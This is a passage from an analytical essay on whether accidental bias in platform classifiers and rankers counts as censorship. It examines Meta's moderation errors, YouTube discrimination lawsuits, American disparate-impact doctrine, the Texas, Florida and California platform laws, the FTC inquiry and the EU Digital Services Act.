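Blocking the hashtag comes closer to meeting Messina's definition than the classifier's errors do. A person chose to block it because it seemed to refer to a terrorist organisation. This was a mistake like the customs officer's about the cookbook.

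The two definitions lead to different verdicts on whether Meta censored Palestinians as a group. By Messina's definition, we can say that Meta censored praise of Hamas and perhaps, by mistake, a mosque's hashtag. But we can't say on BSR's evidence that it censored Palestinians, because nobody has shown that it was trying to. By the biased-sorting definition, we can say so if the error rates really differed, which BSR thought likely but didn't measure.

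### A prime minister's video

In July 2026, Facebook briefly restricted a post by a much more powerful speaker, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The post was a video promising action over leaked examination papers, which had set off the country's largest youth-led protests in more than a decade. According to *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, Meta blamed an "operational error", and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, apologised to the Indian government in August.

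Accounts of the error differ. Sources told NDTV's *Explained* that Meta's automated filters had been reviewing shared copies of the video and had restricted the original as well. Singh (2026) reported in *Algorithms under scanner* that a filter for fake or edited media had wrongly flagged it. The Wire's *Government Summons Meta's Global Head of Public Policy* reported that some users saw a notice that the video was unavailable "due to a legal request".

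The removal led Indian lawmakers to question Meta about algorithmic bias. The question was reasonable, but one removal can't answer it. Suppose a filter checks 10 million acceptable videos and wrongly flags one in 100,000. If one of those 100 mistakes involves a prime minister, newspapers will report it and ignore the rest. To find out whether the filter is biased against Modi's party, an investigator would have to compare its error rates on similar videos from several parties.

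According to Singh, the chairman of the parliamentary committee said that established parties had reached about 23 million people while some new groups linked to protests or special causes had reached as many as 27 million, and suggested that the platform might favour newer or more provocative content. But more people may have wanted to see posts about the protests while they were going on, and the figures don't show how often each group posted.

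The #AlAqsa block was a single mistake too, but it affected everyone who used the hashtag. While it lasted, it biased search results against posts about the mosque. The error in India affected one speaker's video, as far as anyone has shown, so it isn't censorship on the biased-sorting definition. On Messina's definition it arguably is, if the filter restricted the video because it seemed to be a harmful fake. The biased-sorting definition is therefore harder on Meta in the Palestinian case but more lenient in the Indian one.

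Meta has offered to "ringfence" high-profile accounts against such mistakes, according to NDTV's government sources. That would protect prime ministers but not ordinary users whose dialect a classifier misreads, and fewer of the remaining mistakes would make the news.

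## What courts and regulators ask about intention

BSR had to write its own definition of bias for its review of Meta, but courts and regulators start from constitutions, statutes and contracts, which differ on whether intention matters. In the United States, users who lose readers because of a biased classifier usually have to show that someone intended it or that the platform broke a promise. The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for such effects, whether or not they intended them.

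### Whether a platform can violate the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. It doesn't restrain private companies, so users can't successfully sue Facebook under it for hiding their posts, even if Facebook hid them because it disliked their opinions. Some people have tried to get around this by arguing that a large platform acts for the state.

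Black and Hispanic video creators made that argument in a lawsuit filed against YouTube and its owner, Google, in June 2020. They alleged that YouTube's software took account of their race and restricted their videos but not similar videos by white users. Many of the restrictions were in Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and others can turn on to screen out adult material. The creators also complained of lost advertising, shadow bans in search results and exclusion from the "Up Next" recommendations.

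The plaintiffs in *Newman v. Google LLC* (2021) argued that YouTube was powerful enough to count as a private government, and that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts and over moderation, amounted to official approval of discrimination. Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments. An appeals court had already held that YouTube doesn't become part of the state by hosting public speech, however many people use it. Koh also reasoned that Section 230 doesn't compel platforms to do anything, unlike federal rules that made railways test workers for drugs after accidents and send the tests to a government agency.

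### Why the discrimination claim needed an intention

The creators also relied on Section 1981, a federal civil rights law that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It applies to private companies, and YouTube's terms of service are a contract. But plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the company discriminated on purpose, and that they would not have been injured if their race had been different.

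The creators said that YouTube's representatives had admitted at a 2017 meeting that the filtering algorithm targeted Black, LGBT and other minority users. Google denied it. Koh replied that even in the creators' own account, the representatives had described an error in the algorithm rather than an attempt to discriminate, so an admission of unintended bias didn't help the creators' case.

Koh also reasoned that if race had been the motive, most of the creators' videos would have been unavailable in Restricted Mode, but 169 of one creator's 178 videos were available. This is weak evidence of fairness. The nine restricted videos are about 5% of the total. If YouTube restricted 2% of comparable videos by white creators, this creator's rate would be two and a half times theirs, even with 95% of the videos available. But the creators hadn't supplied such a comparison, which would have shown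 a difference in treatment but not a motive. Koh dismissed the claim and allowed them to try again.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers call the kind of discrimination that Section 1981 forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact*, which doesn't require intention, means that a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others without an adequate justification.

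The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants much more often than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they predicted job performance. The Court held that the civil rights law on employment covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

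A disparate-impact employment case has up to three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt. This is the closest American law comes to the biased-sorting definition of censorship, which also depends on whether the company could correct the bias and whether a stated standard justifies it.

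Suppose a court applied these steps to a classifier that wrongly flags 6% of acceptable posts in one dialect and 2% of other acceptable posts. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies have used for hiring since 1978, a disparity is worth investigating if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of another's. Here 94% of acceptable posts in the dialect pass, compared with 98% of other acceptable posts. The ratio is 0.96, so the classifier seems fair. But if the court compared the flags instead, it would find that acceptable posts in the dialect were three times as likely to be flagged. The court would therefore have to choose its measure before deciding whether the platform had anything to justify.

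The established American statutes on disparate impact cover areas such as jobs and housing, and no general one covers the ranking of users' posts. In 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the software that chose who saw housing advertisements discriminated by race and other characteristics, through both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled by agreeing to change the system. The Act doesn't provide the same protection when similar software ranks a tenant's post complaining about a landlord. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although the order couldn't repeal the statutes.

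American courts also distinguish between knowing about a harm and wanting it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that preferred veterans for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislators almost certainly knew how the law would affect women. The Supreme Court upheld it, ruling that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

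*Feeney* concerned the constitutional duties of governments, not platforms. But it makes the same distinction as the earlier comparison of four versions of one classifier: some managers tolerate a bias, while others keep it because they like the result.

### Suing over a promise of equal treatment

After several amendments to their complaint, the creators had dropped the constitutional and intentional discrimination claims, and the case was mainly about a contract. In late 2021, YouTube had added a sentence to its Community Guidelines saying it would "apply them to everyone equally", regardless of the creator's background or political viewpoint. Judge Vince Chhabria held in the District Court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023) that users could enforce this sentence as a promise.

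A contract claim has an advantage for someone who suspects the bias was accidental, because a company can usually break a contract without meaning to. Chhabria asked whether YouTube had treated the creators differently because of their identity, and did not require them to prove hostility. It remains unclear whether a classifier that responds to dialect breaks a promise not to discriminate. YouTube could argue that the classifier responded to words, not race, and the creators could reply that the words were a proxy for race.

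Chhabria thought it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race but found almost nothing to suggest that it had discriminated against these creators. The creators' main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones by users they described as white. Large corporations had posted 26 of the 58, and the creators gave no good reason for counting corporations as white. One comparison matched a discussion of the casting of *The Little Mermaid* with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed video game. Another matched three Donald Trump makeup tutorials, but only the restricted one joked about the Ku Klux Klan.

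In a few pairs, Chhabria could see no obvious difference between one creator's boxing videos and the unrestricted ones, or between equally gory tutorials on Halloween make-up. But the chart didn't show how YouTube had treated the same people's other videos. If YouTube had also restricted some of the white users' gory tutorials and passed some of the Hispanic creator's, the pair would show only that the algorithm made mistakes. Chhabria wrote that "YouTube's promise is not that its algorithm is infallible." Several of the restrictions also dated from before the promise, as did the alleged admissions, which were from 2017. Chhabria thought an algorithm could have changed completely in the four years between the admissions and the promise. After six versions of the complaint, the dismissal was final in that court.

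In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, the law professor Eric Goldman wonders what evidence would have been enough. He points out that Chhabria found the sample too small but also gave little weight to general claims about bias across the site. Perhaps many plaintiffs with a large collection of videos could succeed, or only direct evidence of discriminatory decisions would be enough. Goldman wants a high standard because otherwise any group could hire a statistician to find a significant difference between its posts and someone else's.

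If researchers compare enough groups, an unbiased platform can look biased by chance. Among 200 groups of users, about ten would show a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Investigators can guard against this by naming the group and the measure in advance and repeating the test on new posts. Goldman also argues that everyone thinks platforms are biased against them, and that a platform can't be biased against everyone. It can't be biased against everyone at once, but a classifier could still make more mistakes about each of several minority dialects than about the majority one.

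A high standard of evidence is also harder on users than on companies. Plaintiffs normally have to present a plausible case before a court will order the defendant to hand over internal records. The creators could see their own restrictions, but YouTube held the error rates that might have shown whether those restrictions were part of a pattern. Under this approach, a platform that promises fairness and fails by accident faces more legal risk than one that promises nothing. Goldman advised YouTube to delete its promise of equal treatment.

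### How Texas and Florida defined "censor"

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws against what their supporters called censorship by large platforms. Neither law's definition of "censor" mentions a motive. *Discourse on Social Media Platforms*, a chapter created by Texas's HB 20, defines the term to include removing expression, demonetising it, "de-boosting" it and denying it "equal access or visibility". The definition in Florida's SB 7072 includes deleting posts, restricting them and taking actions that "inhibit the ability of a user to be viewable". The Florida law separately defines shadow banning as limiting a user's exposure, "whether the action is determined by a natural person or an algorithm".

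Both laws restrict censorship as well as define it. The Texas Legislature's *Censorship Prohibited* (2021) forbids platforms from censoring "based on" a user's viewpoint, the viewpoint in a post or a user's location in Texas. Florida requires platforms to apply their standards for censorship and shadow banning consistently among users. The table applies these provisions to a classifier that wrongly demotes posts without anyone intending it.

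| Provision | Does an unintended demotion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Texas definition of "censor" | Probably, because de-boosting can happen by accident |
| Texas ban on censoring by viewpoint | Only if the demotion was "based on" viewpoint |
| Florida definition of "censor" | Probably, if the demotion makes the user harder to see |
| Florida definition of "shadow ban" | Probably, because an algorithm can determine the action |
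| Florida consistency rule | Arguably, if the classifier makes more mistakes about some users |

The Texas definition leaves some doubt about whether intention is required, because its list ends with "or otherwise discriminate against expression". A lawyer could argue that everything on the list must therefore be a kind of discrimination, and that discrimination implies a purpose. But people also use the word when there is no such purpose, as when they say that an exam discriminates against left-handed pupils because the desks are built for right-handed ones. Florida's definitions raise a similar doubt because they cover action "to" limit someone's visibility, which could also imply a purpose.

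The words "based on" matter more, because they can be read in two ways. Suppose a classifier learns to treat a phrase common among opponents of immigration as abuse, and demotes polite posts that contain it. On one reading, the platform censored the posts based on viewpoint, because the classifier responded to language that expresses the viewpoint. On another, the platform acted on a mistaken prediction of abuse, and viewpoint was not among its reasons. The dialect case is harder to fit into the Texas ban, because a dialect isn't a viewpoint. Even if most of its speakers live in Texas, the classifier responds to their spelling, not their location.

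Texas's HB 20 defines censorship largely by its effects, but its ban may depend on a platform's reasons. Anyone who cites the statute to show that the law treats unintended demotion as censorship should say whether they mean the definition or the ban.

### When a feed counts as the platform's own speech

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both states' laws as unconstitutional. It argued that choosing what goes into a feed is speech, as choosing articles is for a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. The majority still said that Facebook and YouTube are engaged in expression when they apply content standards to their main feeds, so the First Amendment limits how far a state can interfere.

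A platform that deliberately demotes an opinion it finds offensive has a strong claim to protection from a state law forbidding the demotion. But if censorship is defined by intent, the platform's best evidence that it was speaking would also be evidence that it was censoring. A platform that demotes the same opinion by accident can't easily say that the demotion expressed its views.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms. As quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog on American law, she wrote that the First Amendment protects people's choice to remove posts promoting a political candidate, even if an algorithm they built to find the posts does most of the deleting. But she doubted that the same holds for an algorithm that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like. The blog also gives her example of a platform that hands control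 to an AI tool and simply asks it to remove "hateful" content.

Platforms that use language models as moderators come close to this last example. Suppose one gives its model a one-line instruction to remove hate, and the model removes a friendly greeting in a dialect that none of the staff can read. The company chose the aim, but nobody there formed an opinion about the greeting. A long written policy with examples would make it clearer what people contributed to the decision, though the model could still misapply it.

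The majority also said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds that predict what users want solely from their behaviour, without applying any independent content standards.

### California's law on personalised feeds

The question came up again with SB 976, a 2024 California law that generally bars platforms from giving children feeds based on their data or past behaviour unless a parent consents. The law calls these *addictive feeds*, though the companies call them personalised. Platforms can still show children posts from accounts the children have asked to see, results for their searches and recommendations that don't depend on personal information.

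NetChoice first challenged the law as a whole and mostly lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, in an opinion by Nelson (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025). *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, explains that NetChoice hadn't shown how each company's feed worked or what it expressed. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases with evidence about their systems.

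On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to stop California from enforcing the rules on feeds. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) found that the companies were unlikely to show that personalised feeds express anything. The feeds convey at most that a user will probably find a post interesting, and the companies rely on software to identify those posts. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A feed might fill with cat videos because the user seems to like them, rather than because anyone in charge thinks cats are good.

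The companies replied that people design these systems, for instance by deciding that they should maximise engagement. Davila answered that setting this goal isn't an expressive choice, because the employees don't decide which posts will meet it. The companies also argued that ranking can't be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila thought it could, because the companies first apply written rules about what they disapprove of, such as hate speech, and then use predictions to sort what remains. The rules express a moral judgement and apply to everyone, while the predictions depend on the user.

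A feed probably reflects more than its users' preferences. Meta's and X's systems both combine predictions about the user, but someone at each company has to decide how much each reaction counts. The platform makes a choice when it sets those weights, as X did when it cut the value of a reply, but that choice doesn't necessarily communicate an opinion.

Ranking and moderation also overlap more than Davila's two stages suggest. When a platform demotes borderline posts, their place in the feed depends on both a prediction about the reader and a rule about the post. Davila accepted that demotion under a platform's standards is content moderation, but held that some moderation doesn't make the whole feed expressive.

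In a related criticism, the legal scholar Clay Calvert argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) that programmers make an editorial choice when they build an algorithm to show people what they will find interesting. He also asks why a judgement that a post is bad should receive protection when a judgement that someone will enjoy it does not. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors argue that the First Amendment also covers how messages "fit together in a specific compilation", according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

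Other scholars support California, and a group of them argue in a brief filed with EPIC (2026) that profiling users' behaviour is not expressive. Davila quoted their point that these systems evaluate users, not messages, and so do not take account of what the posts mean. This describes a ranker better than a hate speech classifier, which classifies posts by what they say.

Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and two other organisations argue that the restriction violates teenagers' rights as well as the companies'. Davila had rejected that argument because children can still search for the posts. But searching helps only if they know what to look for, and a teenager can't search for a singer they would have first heard of through the feed.

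Davila's ruling was preliminary and, according to the order, could change with further evidence. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal, finding that they hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 6 October, when California's attorney general defended the law in a court filing (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

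### A platform that is neither censor nor speaker

Suppose Davila is right, and a ranker that shows posts in a minority dialect to few outsiders merely reflects what outsiders reply to. Then the platform isn't speaking when it ranks those posts low. On Messina's definition, it isn't censoring them either, because nobody tried to suppress them. Thousands of authors may still lose readers through a system that one company owns.

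The authors would still have a remedy. If ranking isn't speech, the First Amendment is less of an obstacle to laws about it, and a state could more easily require platforms to test their feeds for unequal effects. A company cleared of censorship on this ground would therefore have a weaker defence against regulation. Under the biased-sorting definition, it could be a censor without being a speaker, because that definition doesn't depend on what anyone meant to express.

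The more a platform claims its feed as its own speech, the harder it is to blame an unwelcome tilt on the algorithm. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied similar reasoning to Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's speech. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. Relying on *Moody*, the court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.

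A platform can consistently claim that some of its ranking decisions express editorial judgement and that others are mistakes. A company might express a view by banning hate speech and still misread a dialect by accident, just as a newspaper can express its editor's opinion on a front page that contains a misprint. Calling the error an accident becomes less convincing once the company knows about it and keeps repeating it. The company also can't consistently tell a court that every detail of the ranking reflects editorial judgement and then tell users that nobody judged their posts.

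### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025 and took comments until May. It asked people to report platforms that had denied or reduced users' access to services because of what they said or whom they associated with. Its examples included shadow banning and demonetisation.

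The FTC's main consumer protection powers don't depend on intention, although the inquiry's subject suggests deliberate suppression. A company's claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed the claim. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A platform that advertises equal treatment while its classifier penalises one dialect might therefore be at risk under either rule, though it could argue that the First Amendment protects its moderation.

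A request for comments can't establish that a platform broke the law, and people who write in about shadow bans find them as hard to diagnose as other users do. The FTC did act on a related complaint in June 2025, when it allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG to merge on condition that they did not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. That condition covers deliberate boycotts by companies, so it sets no precedent for a biased classifier.

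### Risk instead of intention in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, among them freedom of expression and non-discrimination. The assessment must cover the platform's recommender and moderation systems.

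A company can't meet this duty by showing that its employees meant well. If researchers have found that hate speech classifiers misread a dialect, a similar effect on the company's own platform is foreseeable, and the company should test for it even if no one has complained. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and these can include testing and adapting the algorithms.

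Articles 34 and 35 don't require a platform to eliminate every difference between groups, and they don't set a maximum error rate. A company could decide that a bias against a small dialect is too slight to count as a systemic risk. It also writes the first assessment, so it has some freedom to choose what to measure. The DSA also requires yearly independent audits and lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Such data could supply the comparison that the creators in *Newman* lacked.

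Article 17 requires a platform to give a user clear reasons when it restricts their post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. Demotion counts as a restriction. The platform must also say whether it used automated means and how the user can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone.

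An Amsterdam court applied these rules to a shadow ban in 2024. X had made Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account harder to find after Mekić shared an article about a proposed EU law against child abuse material. X's automated system had apparently mistaken the post for something harmful. The court held that X had broken the DSA by not giving Mekić proper reasons. Mekić did not have to prove that X wanted to silence critics of the proposal.

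Article 17 helps authors less when a ranker merely predicts that few people will reply to a post. The platform hasn't decided that the post breaks a rule, so it doesn't owe the author an explanation. Étienne Brown's definition of hidden moderation doesn't cover this case either. Authors who write in the minority dialect would therefore receive notices about posts that a classifier wrongly flagged, but not about posts that lost readers because outsiders skip unfamiliar spelling. Article 27 requires a general description of the ranking criteria, but it wouldn't tell these authors how their own posts were ranked.

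Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. This right belongs to readers, so it helps authors only indirectly. Suppose a profiled feed reduces a group's audience from 100,000 readers to 80,000, and 5% of readers switch to a feed that removes the disadvantage. The audience rises to 81,000, which recovers a twentieth of the loss. Switching might recover nothing if a hate speech classifier caused the loss, because a platform can apply the same classifier to a feed without profiling.

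### The proceedings against X and TikTok

The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later over its blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. That decision did not settle whether X's ranking was biased.

In January 2026, the Commission extended the proceedings to X's recommender systems, including its planned switch to a Grok-based one. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced systemic risks. A finding against X would not require proof that Musk or anyone else wanted to favour one side. It also wouldn't by itself show that X had suppressed a particular group, because a company can break the rules by failing to look for a risk.

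The Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok in November 2026 concern users' exposure to harmful content, not the suppression of their speech, so they don't support a claim that the EU has found TikTok guilty of biased demotion. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

Reducing one kind of risk can also increase the other. If a company lowers a classifier's threshold to protect users from harmful posts, the extra false positives could be mainly posts in a dialect that the classifier already misclassifies. Article 35 requires platforms to pay particular attention to how their safety measures affect fundamental rights, so the company should measure the new errors for each group as well as the harm prevented.
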